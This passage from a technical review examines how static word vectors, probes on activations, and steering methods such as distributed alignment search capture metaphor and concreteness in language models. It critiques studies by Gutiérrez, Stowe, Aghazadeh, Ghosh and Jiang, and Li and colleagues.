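Lakoff defined a conceptual metaphor as "a mapping (in the mathematical sense)," in a passage that Leto and colleagues quote. The second half of the 2016 paper takes the definition at its word and tries to learn the mapping as a matrix $C$:

$$A_{\text{MET}(a)}\,n\approx C\,A_{\text{LIT}(a)}\,n$$

For example, the literal matrix for "sweet," learned from phrases about food and drink, predicts the vector that "sweet victory" would have if "sweet" described a taste. The matrix $C$ should turn that prediction into the vector the phrase has in actual use.

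The researchers used a single $C$ for all the adjectives in a source domain. To test it on "sweet," they learned it from metaphorical phrases with "bitter" and "sour," without any metaphorical uses of "sweet." This test required at least three adjectives in each domain, which left six domains, 19 adjectives and 6,987 phrases.

Compared with using the literal matrix unchanged, applying $C$ reduced the error on metaphorical phrases by 11.5 percent (p < .001). It helped for 18 of the 19 adjectives and, on average, in all six domains. As a classifier, this method had an F-score of 0.793, compared with 0.838 for separate matrices on the same phrases, although the separate matrices had learned from metaphorical uses of the adjective in question. (The 0.793 may be a misprint, because the precision and recall printed beside it would give 0.764. Either figure beats the simpler methods, the best of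 which scored 0.703.)

So something about the shift from literal to metaphorical use carries over from "bitter" and "sour" to "sweet." This fits the claim that mappings are systematic and extend to new expressions, but the shift may not be specific to taste. The paper does not report applying the matrix learned for temperature to taste adjectives. If that matrix worked just as well, $C$ would represent a general shift from concrete to abstract uses instead of a particular metaphor.

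A single matrix can cover more than one conceptual metaphor because the researchers grouped phrases by source domain alone. The temperature matrix, for example, covered both "warm welcome" (affection) and "heated debate" (anger).

This result supports the idea of a linear map between domains, and it should not be taken as evidence for a single metaphor direction. Suppose a vector had two numbers, the first for taste and the second for emotion, and the literal senses of "sweet" and "bitter" were (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The matrix

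$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns them into (0, 2) and (0, −2), a pleasant emotion and an unpleasant one. "Sweet" has moved by (−2, 2) and "bitter" by (2, −2), exactly the opposite way. No single vector added to both could do this. Whether the real data needed a matrix is less certain, because the paper does not compare $C$ with adding a constant vector.

$C$ relates two senses of one adjective applied to the same noun, whereas the linear map described earlier for ARGUMENT IS WAR would pair the concepts of one domain with those of another, for example by sending "surrender" to "concede."

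Gutiérrez and colleagues argued that because the mapping can be recovered from patterns in text, a lifetime of hearing and reading metaphors may be enough to explain why metaphorical thought is so common in adults, without any appeal to bodily experience. This does not settle how people acquire metaphors, because the patterns in the text may come from the writers' own bodily experience.

### Adding the difference between two domains

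In *Metaphor Generation with Conceptual Mappings*, Stowe, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2021) aimed to generate metaphors on request. They used frames from FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they evoke, as domains. They took 1.8 million short passages containing a verb, replaced the verb with the name of its frame, and trained vectors of 50 numbers on the result, so that frames and ordinary words had vectors in the same space.

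Their simpler system, CM-Lex, takes a literal verb and adds the difference between two frames:

$$v_{\text{new}}=v_{\text{verb}}+(f_{\text{source}}-f_{\text{target}})$$

It then picks the word nearest to $v_{\text{new}}$. In "The party ended as soon as she left," adding DEATH and subtracting CAUSE_TO_END should ideally change "ended" to "died." Stowe and colleagues call this a linear transformation, though it is the simplest kind, in which every verb moves by the same amount.

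CM-Lex produced "boiling" for the sentence "People were running out of the theater" and a frame for the motion of fluids, and the raters liked the result. For "He resisted the panic of vertigo" and a frame for quarreling, it produced "confrontations," a noun where the sentence needed a verb.

Three experts in metaphor rated the outputs from 1 to 4, or 0 if they were unintelligible. On 150 sentences with known mappings, CM-Lex averaged 2.43 for evoking the intended source domain. MERMAID, an earlier neural system with no information about domains, averaged 2.12. The experts rated MERMAID's sentences as more metaphorical, at 2.56 against 2.34. They agreed only moderately about source domains (an alpha of 0.37, where 0 is chance), so the 0.3 difference in source-domain scores is weak evidence.

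It is also unclear how much CM-Lex's success reveals about metaphor. A frame's vector tends to lie near the vectors of words that evoke the frame, so adding the difference between two frames' vectors to a word's vector will tend to move it from one frame's neighborhood to the other's, even if no speaker has ever connected the two domains.

CM-Lex's rating for source domain fell to 1.14 when the researchers chose source frames that their data had never paired with the target. They attributed failures of this kind to some pairs of domains being too incongruent to support a metaphor. Incongruence may explain part of the drop, but their other system, a neural network trained on 248,000 pairs of literal and metaphorical sentences, still scored 2.01 on the same frames, down from 2.87. For one unseen pair, CM-Lex produced "Giffen" as a verb, which looks more like the result of poor vectors than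 of a poor metaphor.

### One vector per word

These word vectors are static, meaning a word has the same vector in every sentence. The vector for "rose" averages over its uses for balloons, prices and flowers. If it lies close to words for both height and quantity, that may simply be because English uses the same word for both. This confound also affects studies of activations.

Gutiérrez and colleagues partly avoided the problem by giving each phrase its own vector, but they still gave each noun only one. They noticed the effect in "warm reception," where the vector for "reception" was similar to those for "foyer" and "refreshment" in their corpus. Both the predicted vectors and the classifications tended to be worse for metaphorical phrases with such nouns.

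Static vectors can represent a scale as a direction. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted a direction for pleasantness in a standard set of static vectors, and words' positions along it correlated with human ratings at 0.73. This result concerns only one scale.

Semantic distance between domains is also an unreliable guide to metaphor. *Diachronic Data Analysis Supports and Refines Conceptual Metaphor Theory* (2022) built a network of domains linked by historical metaphors. Distances between domains based on their roles in this network correlated only weakly with the semantic distances used in language technology.

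Static word vectors are a lookup table. A researcher can measure the cosine between "up" and "more", or fit a matrix that maps one domain to another, but cannot tell whether anything uses the relationship. Testing that requires steering, which needs a model that computes with its vectors.

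## Reading metaphorical use and concreteness from activations

Unlike static word vectors, activations could be used to distinguish the metaphorical "rose" in "prices rose" from the literal one in "the balloon rose." To test whether this works in general, researchers train a metaphor probe to predict from activations whether annotators marked a word as metaphorical or literal. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

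A probe may be highly accurate because the model encodes the use as metaphorical, or because the activation encodes which word it is and the probe has learned from its training labels which words are usually metaphorical.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the second possibility. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

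$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, with probes for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could learn almost any labeling of the vocabulary, so its extra 0.1 points of accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

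A control task for metaphor might give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so that "rose" is always metaphorical and "warm" always literal. Real labels change with context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a similar objection about parts of speech. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the model's weights were random, so that accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe.

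A stricter control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict success or failure from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only the position. Shuffling the labels among activations at the same position kept each position's success rate but broke any other link between activation and label. Probes with the real labels did better than those with shuffled labels in all 50 comparisons. A study of metaphor probes could use the same control by shuffling labels among uses of the same word or among equally concrete uses.

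### Early probes for metaphor

In *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh probed BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early transformers with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters each. They used four datasets, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. As a baseline, they probed a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language but still gives different words different vectors.

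On LCC, drawn mostly from web pages and news, the probe was right 74.9 percent of the time with the random network, 88.3 percent with BERT and 89.3 percent with ELECTRA. The random network, which had no training on text, therefore achieved about two-thirds of BERT's advantage over guessing. On TroFi, which covers 51 English verbs in the *Wall Street Journal*, the random network scored 67.3 percent and BERT 68.6 percent, which is almost no evidence that BERT had learned anything relevant. Results on the other two datasets, both from the VUA corpus, were closer to those for LCC, with BERT scoring 80.3 percent on one of them and the random network 65.9 percent.

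These scores come from a probe that combined all the layers, so they cannot show a direction at any one layer. To compare layers, Aghazadeh and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The number is higher when a probe needs many examples to learn the labels. On LCC, the best layers roughly halved the number of bits. Performance generally improved over the first three to six layers, then declined.

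They also tested whether a probe works on data unlike its training data, which matters for any claim about a general metaphoricity direction. A BERT probe trained on LCC scored 84.3 percent on new LCC sentences but only 59 to 62 percent on the other three datasets. Probes transferred better between languages than between datasets. A probe trained on English using XLM-R, a multilingual model, was right 79.4 percent of the time on Spanish, 75.7 percent on Farsi and 83.9 percent on Russian, while a random network scored between 50 and 54 percent.

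The gap remained when Aghazadeh and colleagues held the model, the amount of training data and the English test set constant. Training on Spanish, Farsi or Russian gave 77 to 78 percent, while training on a different English dataset gave 61 to 69 percent. They attributed this mainly to annotation, since the four languages in LCC share one set of guidelines, but also noted that the LCC data cover similar source and target domains in each language. A probe could therefore succeed in Spanish partly by recognizing subjects that LCC's annotators often marked as metaphorical in English.

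### Concreteness as a rival account

A word is concrete to the extent that it refers to something people can perceive. In a widely used set of ratings from 1 to 5, "bicycle" scores 4.89 and "justice" 1.45. Source domains (such as height or war) are usually more concrete than their target domains (quantity or argument). The standard annotation question, which Gutiérrez and colleagues also used, asks whether a word has a more concrete or otherwise more basic meaning. A probe that detected only how concrete a word is in its context could therefore agree with most of the annotators' labels.

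Some information about concreteness is present in a model's input vectors, before any context is processed. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) grouped RoBERTa's input token vectors into 200 clusters. In 60 of them, the concreteness ratings had a distribution that would almost never occur in a random set of the same size. None of the other four properties they tested, such as pleasantness, had as many such clusters. They cautioned that a cluster might reflect a correlated property instead. The input vectors could help a probe recognize words that are often metaphorical, but they cannot distinguish literal and metaphorical uses of the same word, because they are the same in every sentence.

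In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied concreteness in context using four more recent models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B) and 25,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with a target noun. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "chain" in "the chain of events" cannot reflect "events." Ghosh and Jiang therefore followed each sentence with a question about how concrete the noun was on a scale of 1 to 5, and recorded the activation at the question's last token.

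They trained a neural network with three hidden layers to predict the noun's published rating from this activation. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82 to 0.92 when the prompt included the sentence, and at 0.98 when it gave only the noun. The correlation was probably lower with the sentence because people had rated the words in isolation, and a sentence can change what a noun means. For prompts with sentences, the correlation was highest in the language model's early layers and lower in later ones.

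A probe this flexible needs a control, and Ghosh and Jiang do not report one with random labels. They also do not say whether they kept all the prompts for a noun on the same side of the train-test split. If they did not keep them together, some of the test prompts that gave the noun alone were identical to training prompts, which would inflate the 0.98.

A second dataset gives better evidence because it holds the noun constant. GPT-5.1 wrote a literal and a figurative sentence for each of 600 very concrete nouns. For "roof," one sentence was about a roof damaged in a storm and the other about a roof on employee salaries. Two people checked the sentences, and the researchers kept 500 pairs. In Llama, the network's predictions for the two uses had separated by layer 2 and stayed apart through the last layer. The predictions were above the nouns' published ratings for literal uses and below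 them for figurative uses. The noun itself cannot explain this difference, but the other words in the sentence might, since "salaries" and "policy" are more abstract than "storm" and "repairs."

The separation was smaller for verbs. "Grasped" seems only a little less concrete in "grasped the opportunity" than in "grasped the ball." The smaller separation limits what the study implies about MORE IS UP, which English often expresses with verbs such as "rise" and "fall."

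### A single direction

To find a direction, Ghosh and Jiang took the Wikipedia sentences whose nouns had ratings of at least 4 or at most 2, about 2,200 in each group. At every layer, they computed the difference-of-means vector between the two groups. They stacked these vectors and extracted their dominant direction with singular value decomposition.

Ghosh and Jiang tested this direction on the 500 pairs. From the middle layers onward, a randomly chosen literal use scored higher than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90 percent of the time (an AUROC of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They concluded that the models compress concreteness into one direction in their later layers. The result does show that one direction is enough to separate most of the pairs.

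The evidence for compression is weaker. Using two, three or four directions lowered the AUROC, but the scores along the directions were averaged, and averaging a good score with poorer ones can lower the AUROC even if the extra directions contain useful information. The method may also explain why early layers performed worse. If the difference vectors are longer in later layers, those layers will have more influence on a direction extracted from all layers together.

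The most important result for the rival account came when Ghosh and Jiang applied the direction to datasets of figurative language. They projected the target noun's activation onto the direction, without training on metaphor labels. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier on the full activation for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of language | Dataset | Concreteness direction | Trained classifier |
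|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | VUA | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Metaphor | MUNCH | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Idiom | MAGPIE | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Idiom | EPIE | 0.953 | 0.992 |
| Metonymy | ConMeC | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| Metonymy | MetFuse | 0.857 | 0.963 |

On the two metaphor datasets, VUA and MUNCH, a direction in Llama's activations built from concreteness ratings of ordinary nouns did almost as well as a classifier trained to recognize metaphor. The datasets are not independent, because MUNCH draws on the same corpus as VUA. The other three models gave similar results. Concreteness could account for nearly all of the classifier's success, so that success alone does not show that Llama represents metaphoricity.

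In metonymy, a word stands for something associated with it, as in "the church joined the movement," where "church" means its members. The noun still refers to something fairly concrete. The trained classifier did much better than the concreteness direction on MetFuse, so Llama's activations contain information about figurative use that this direction doesn't capture. Both did poorly on ConMeC, so the direction's failure there is hard to interpret.

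The comparison does not prove that metaphor probes detect only concreteness. Ghosh and Jiang acknowledged that their direction may encode correlated properties, which could include metaphoricity. Also, the literal examples from VUA and MUNCH were a separate sample of nouns, so differences between the nouns may account for some of the score.

Separating the two accounts requires cases where they predict different labels. One kind is a word that is abstract but literal, such as "root" in "square root." Ghosh and Jiang removed 14 such sentences from those GPT-5.1 had written, which was reasonable for their purposes, but a test of the rival account would need many more. It would also need metaphors in which one concrete thing stands for another, such as "a spider's web of unsightly overhead wires" in VUA. A metaphor probe should label that phrase metaphorical and "square root" literal, while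 a concreteness probe would tend to do the opposite.

### Steering with the concreteness direction

Ghosh and Jiang also added multiples of the direction to each model's activations while it rewrote sentences "clearly and naturally." They used 100 literal and 100 figurative sentences, and two people judged the results. Without steering, no literal sentence became figurative. Steering toward low concreteness made 9 to 15 of the 100 figurative, depending on the model. The models made 39 to 52 of the figurative sentences literal without steering, and steering toward high concreteness raised this to 67 to 75.

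The direction therefore has some effect on the output, mostly toward literal language. The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to concreteness. The examples also cast doubt on this. In one, steering toward low concreteness turned a sentence about a woman pushing a heavy door into one in which the door "battled her attempts to push it open." The new sentence is figurative, but the noun "door" is as concrete as before.

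Because concreteness and metaphor overlap, the metaphoricity directions that Li and colleagues used for steering may partly be directions for concreteness.

### Surface features

Concreteness is at least part of a word's meaning in context. Some tests of model behavior show that other cues have even less to do with metaphor. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) gave seven models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. For example, "He absorbed the costs for the accident" implies that he paid them. They took the pairs from five datasets and used another model, Command R+, to rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally.

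The strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, did worse on the literal versions than on the metaphorical originals in all five datasets. If metaphor made the task hard, it should have done better on the literal ones. On IMPLI, one of the datasets, its accuracy fell from 95.0 to 87.6 percent. The rewriting had also made the sentences in each pair less alike, raising the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other from 12 to 35. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri concluded that shared wording and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does.

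Their evidence shows that surface features matter, but it does not isolate the effect of those features. Some paraphrases were faulty. One replaced "muse" with a statement that the woman worked as a model, which does not imply that she was a muse, and others still contained metaphors. The pattern also varies across datasets. Qwen scored 90.5 percent on Meta4XNLI, whose paired sentences differ by about 101 edits, and 85.2 percent on Fig-QA, whose pairs differ by 27. Meta4XNLI's sentences are much longer, so the raw number of edits is a poor measure of their overlap.

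Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* that bad grammar can help a model detect metaphor. They replaced the metaphorical word in sentences from MUNCH with a related word of a different part of speech, so that "the council appealed" became "the council complainant." All seven models detected more metaphors in the altered sentences than in the originals, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from 34.7 to 43.7 percent. This suggests that the models treat odd word combinations as a sign of metaphor, although the two sets of sentences differ because fewer than half of the originals had a suitable replacement.

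If the metaphorical examples in a probe's training data are longer, odder or about different subjects than the literal ones, the probe can pick up on those differences instead of metaphor. Testing it on new sentences from the same dataset will not expose the problem, because they have the same bias. Exposing it requires pairs matched for these features, or a test on a dataset built in another way. The drop from 84 percent to about 60 when Aghazadeh and colleagues changed datasets suggests such cues can matter a good deal.

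A model's behavior also helps in interpreting a probe's success. Ye and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B detected about 53 percent of the metaphors in MUNCH when asked, which they considered close to chance. In the same model, Ghosh and Jiang's concreteness direction had an AUROC of 0.932 on nouns from MUNCH. The two studies used different measures and selected examples differently, but a model's activations can evidently contain information that the model makes little use of in its answers.

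### Two domains without a mapping

The probing result closest to conceptual metaphor comes from Aghazadeh and colleagues, who trained probes to predict the source and target domains that LCC's annotators recorded for each metaphor. Information about the source domain was strongest in layers 2 to 6, while information about the target domain generally increased through the network. They suggested that the middle layers are best for detecting metaphor because both domains are available there and a probe can pick up the contrast between them.

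For "we won the argument," such probes might identify war as the source and argument as the target. They could do so even if the model had no further connection between the two, because "won" suggests war and "argument" names the target. None of these probes tests whether the model links the concepts that ARGUMENT IS WAR pairs, such as surrendering and conceding. Showing such a mapping would require comparing the concepts of one domain with those of the other. Activations do contain information that distinguishes metaphorical from literal uses, though much of it may be about concreteness.

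## Steering models between literal and metaphorical output

Steering tests whether a model uses the information about metaphor that probes find in its activations. Li and colleagues steered seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have about 7 to 72 billion parameters.

The test sentences were short and followed fixed patterns. One set had 130 groups of sentences built around metaphorical nouns, such as "The book is a puzzle." ChatGPT had shortened these from longer metaphors that people wrote. Another set had sentences such as "The welcome is warm," built from 100 adjective-noun pairs with literal and metaphorical uses. The largest set had 8,591 sentences made from adjective phrases that Gutiérrez and colleagues had labeled. Li and colleagues also tried a set with verbs, but the models labeled its sentences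 too poorly for the set to be worth studying, so the results do not cover metaphors like "prices rose."

The model had three tasks. In identification, the prompt shows four labeled sentences and then a new one, which the model must label "literal" or "metaphoric." In interpretation, the model judges whether a paraphrase is apt, for example whether "The politician is a wall" means that the politician is transparent. In generation, the model explains in its own words what an adjective means in a given sentence.

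Before any steering, the seven models labeled 65 to 93 percent of the sentences correctly, depending on the model and the dataset, and judged 70 to 86 percent of the paraphrases correctly. (An eighth model, Gemma 2 27B, got only 46 percent of the largest set right, and the researchers left it out of that part of the study.)

### Where the information is

Li and colleagues decided where to intervene by using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They put each of two sentences that differ by one word, "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry," into the identification prompt. They ran the model on the "wit" prompt and saved its activation at every token and layer. Then they ran it on the "skin" prompt, replaced one activation at a time with the saved one, and measured how much more probable "metaphoric" became relative to "literal."

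Unsurprisingly, the replacements had a strong effect at the noun, where the sentences differ, and at the colon at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. They also had a strong effect at the period at the end of the sentence and the token just before it.

The period is useful because it is the same token in both prompts. It starts with the same embedding in each, so any later difference in its activation must have come from the earlier words through attention. It also follows both "wit" and "dry," so its activation, unlike the one at "wit," can hold information about the combination. In Llama 3.1 8B, the period's influence was greatest at layer 11.

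Patching replaces the whole activation, including the information that the sentence is about wit rather than skin. Supporting a claim about metaphor in particular therefore requires a narrower intervention.

### Adding one direction

The simplest narrower intervention adds the difference-of-means vector between metaphorical and literal sentences. Li and colleagues measured its effect as a share of the gap that the model itself makes between the two kinds of sentence. Let $G$ be the average probability of "metaphoric" minus that of "literal," and $G'$ the same quantity after steering. For literal sentences, the effect is

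$$\frac{G'_{\text{lit}}-G_{\text{lit}}}{G_{\text{met}}-G_{\text{lit}}}$$

A value of 0 means nothing changed. A value of 1 means the model's answers for literal sentences have moved, on average, all the way to where they normally are for metaphorical ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction derived from the adjective sentences had an effect of 0.471 on literal adjective sentences. It moved metaphorical ones the opposite way, with an effect of 0.227. A direction derived from the noun sentences had a larger effect on literal adjective sentences, 0.666, which is decent evidence that the direction does not depend on one part of speech. Transfer from adjectives to nouns was weaker but positive in every model, ranging from 0.015 for one direction of steering in Mixtral to 0.561 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

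The logistic probe's direction had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B (at most 0.051 on this task), although it came from the same activations as the difference of means. In the Gemma models, it often worked better than the difference of means. So a direction that separates two classes may not be the one that changes the model's answer.

In the reported runs, adding the direction flipped 8 to 75 percent of the labels the model had originally gotten right, but only 4 to 19 percent on the interpretation task. Each percentage is based on fewer than 30 sentences.

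### Distributed alignment search

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead looks for the part of the activation that controls a particular answer. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and illustrated it with a network small enough to check by hand.

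The network computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two internal numbers, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the numbers are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose we want to change only the first input from false to true. If we start with the numbers for (0, 1) and replace −0.34 with 0.60, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false" when the correct output is "true."

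The copy fails because each internal number mixes both inputs. If we rotate the pair by 20 degrees in the right direction, each coordinate corresponds to one input. We can then swap the first coordinate, rotate back, and get the correct answer. DAS searches for such a rotation automatically.

In a language model, the procedure starts with a base prompt, whose answer the researcher wants to change, and a source prompt, which supplies the replacement. Instead of a full rotation, Li and colleagues learned the matrix $R$ of their steering formula, whose columns span a subspace. An exchange between two prompts puts the source activation where that formula has the target average:

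$$h'=h_{\text{base}}-RR^{\top}h_{\text{base}}+RR^{\top}h_{\text{source}}$$

If the subspace were just the first coordinate, a base of (2, 5) and a source of (−3, 1) would give (−3, 5). Li and colleagues describe an exchange between two prompts but print only the version with the average.

To train $R$, they alternated between putting activations from literal prompts into metaphorical ones and the reverse. After each swap, they adjusted $R$ to raise the new label's score and lower the original label's. Training ran for 1,000 steps on activations at the period, with the language model's weights fixed. They tried subspaces of several sizes because basic DAS requires a manual search for the size (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023). Subspaces with 16 or 32 dimensions worked best.

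Success is measured by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts, in this case a flipped label on a held-out sentence. Accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 across the seven models. The subspaces therefore have real control over the label, but in every model at least 16 percent of the labels did not flip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some information about metaphor must lie outside these subspaces.

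### One subspace or eight

The phrases in the largest dataset come from eight source domains. If metaphoricity is a general property, a subspace trained on all eight should work for each of them. If a model handles each domain separately, a subspace trained only on temperature phrases should do better on those phrases than one trained on all eight domains.

The pooled subspace was more accurate than the single-domain subspaces in all eight domains and all seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on depth adjectives was 0.910, compared with 0.343 for a subspace trained only on depth. The difference was much smaller for temperature adjectives, at 0.568 compared with 0.470. Li and colleagues concluded that they had "learnt a general concept of metaphor."

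The pooled subspace had also been trained on many more examples. As a control, they retrained it for Gemma 2 9B on a smaller sample whose size was set by the smallest domain, which had 255 training examples.

| Domain | Pooled, all examples | Pooled, reduced sample | Single domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.581 | 0.513 | 0.441 |
| Depth | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.227 |
| Light | 0.580 | 0.412 | 0.524 |
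| Strength | 0.919 | 0.850 | 0.776 |
| Substance | 0.643 | 0.524 | 0.500 |
| Taste | 0.830 | 0.750 | 0.587 |
| Temperature | 0.650 | 0.447 | 0.583 |
| Texture | 0.767 | 0.587 | 0.506 |

The reduced version did worse than the single-domain subspace on light and temperature, and its lead on substance was too small to distinguish from chance. It did clearly better in the other five domains, so the amount of data explains part of the advantage but probably not all of it. The paper is also unclear about whether 255 is the total number of examples or the number taken from each domain. If it is the number from each domain, the pooled sample would still have 2,040 examples, eight times as many as the smallest domain.

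A bigger gap is that the design never tested the pooled subspace on an unfamiliar domain. The evaluation sentences were new, but the subspace had been trained on other sentences from the same domain. The transfer between nouns and adjectives comes closer to such a test, though it used the difference of means instead of a learned subspace.

### A concept or a coming answer

Li and colleagues also tried to correct the models' labeling errors. Adding the difference of means, a single direction, corrected 54 to 88 percent of a sample of these errors, and the learned subspace, which had 16 or 32 dimensions, corrected 45 to 91 percent. The averages across the seven models were 67 and 69 percent, so the extra dimensions helped little here.

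The repairs do not show that steering improves how the model processes the sentence, because the researchers already knew the right label and pushed the activation toward it. Any vector that made "metaphoric" more likely would correct the label of a metaphorical sentence that the model had called literal, whatever else the vector represented.

This matters because $R$ was trained only to change the score of a label word. By the last period, the model has processed four labeled sentences in the same format and could already be computing its answer. A subspace that encoded only whether the next label will be "metaphoric" would do very well on the training objective. It would also benefit from pooling the eight domains and would transfer between nouns and adjectives, because the labels are the same throughout.

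Other work makes this worry reasonable. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) found that when a prompt includes a few worked examples of a task, a small subspace carries most of the recoverable signal about that task. With four or more examples, an intervention limited to 73 dimensions reached about 66 percent, compared with up to 75 percent for the full model.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace that was less abstract than it seemed. In a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the subspace seemed to encode "the first word entails the second", and swapping its values between inputs gave the predicted answer every time. But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one identifying each word. The model had stored the two words separately, and applying DAS had made them look like a relation. In another network, trained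 to compare pairs of objects, a subspace for equality did not split in this way.

Li and colleagues do not report a similar check. Their subspace could contain information about the noun, because Boisson and colleagues showed that the noun alone is nearly enough to classify these phrases.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) corrupts the descriptions, the labels and the final query of a few-shot prompt separately, to see what each contributes. A similar control for metaphor could separate the label from the concept by swapping the two label words in the examples, so that "The sand is white" is labeled "metaphoric." The old subspace would encode the word if it still made the model say "metaphoric," and the kind of sentence if it now made the model say "literal."

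### Explaining an adjective

The generation task partly addresses this objection because its prompt does not contain the label words. The prompt explains five adjectives, alternating between metaphorical and literal uses, and the model must then explain the meaning of a sixth. A vector that encoded only the word "metaphoric" should not change that explanation in any sensible way.

Li and colleagues steered every token the model generated. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, then judged whether the first sentence of each explanation described a literal or a metaphorical meaning. The researchers counted a flip only if the judge had classified the unsteered explanation correctly and gave the steered one the opposite label. They counted repetitive output as a failure.

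Steering at $\alpha=1$, the strength that had worked for labels, had almost no effect on explanations. It flipped no more than 8 percent of them in the Gemma and Qwen models. The best strength on average was $\alpha=5$, and the table compares the rates at this strength with those for labels. All figures are percentages. Where there are two, the first is for the difference of means and the second is for the subspace.

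| Model | Labels flipped by subspace | Wrong labels repaired | Explanations made metaphorical | Explanations made literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81 | 75 / 86 | 33 / 12 | 25 / 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 54 / 71 | 44 / 34 | 3 / 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 57 / 65 | 34 / 28 | 15 / 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 64 / 45 | 52 / 19 | 28 / 10 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 69 | 72 / 61 | 38 / 16 | 24 / 11 |
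| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83 | 62 / 61 | 26 / 47 | 21 / 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84 | 88 / 91 | 29 / 15 | 8 / 19 |

Adding the difference of means made an average of 37 percent of the literal explanations metaphorical, compared with 24 percent for the subspace. The averages for making metaphorical explanations literal were 18 and 13 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that steering toward literal meanings is harder because a reader can more easily imagine warm coffee as affectionate than a warm welcome as having a temperature.

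The need for a larger $\alpha$ is a weakness. With the subspace method, $\alpha=1$ moves the relevant part of the activation to the target average, and $\alpha=5$ moves it five times as far, well past that average. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even ordinary interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and that these can set off pathways the model does not normally use. At $\alpha=10$, the subspace method flipped none of Llama 3.1 70B's literal explanations.

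The judge adds more uncertainty. One of the researchers labeled 100 of Gemma 2 9B's outputs by hand and agreed with the judge on 79 of them (kappa = 0.60). With that much disagreement, a flip rate of 12 percent is hard to distinguish from noise, and the paper does not report the flip rate for random vectors of the same size.

The judge's instructions also define a metaphorical meaning as describing an abstract, figurative or emotional property, and a literal meaning as describing a physical, concrete or sensory one. A direction that only made explanations more abstract would therefore score well. The same confound between metaphor and concreteness affects the probes.

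Li and colleagues offer two interpretations of the gap between labels and explanations, but their results don't show which is correct. The subspace may be specialized for classification, and the model may use another representation of metaphor to generate text. Alternatively, classification and generation may share part of a representation, since the same subspace has at least some effect on both.

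### "Icy pavement"

The most informative result may be a single example. Llama 3.1 8B explained "icy" in "The pavement was icy" as "extremely cold and slippery," but when steered toward metaphor by either method, it explained the word as "extremely cold and unfriendly."

That is a sensible metaphorical meaning of "icy," from the familiar conceptual metaphor AFFECTION IS WARMTH. But the steering vector is an unlikely source for the link between cold and unfriendliness, because it averages adjectives from eight source domains, including "deep," "rough" and "bitter," and most of these have nothing to do with temperature or affection.

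In a second example, the unsteered model explained "heated," in a sentence about a washer, as "having a high temperature." Steering with the subspace from the same training changed this to "having a strong, intense, or passionate quality." The same intervention produced unfriendliness for "icy" and passion for "heated." It pushes the model toward a metaphorical sense, but the particular sense must come from what the model already associates with each word.

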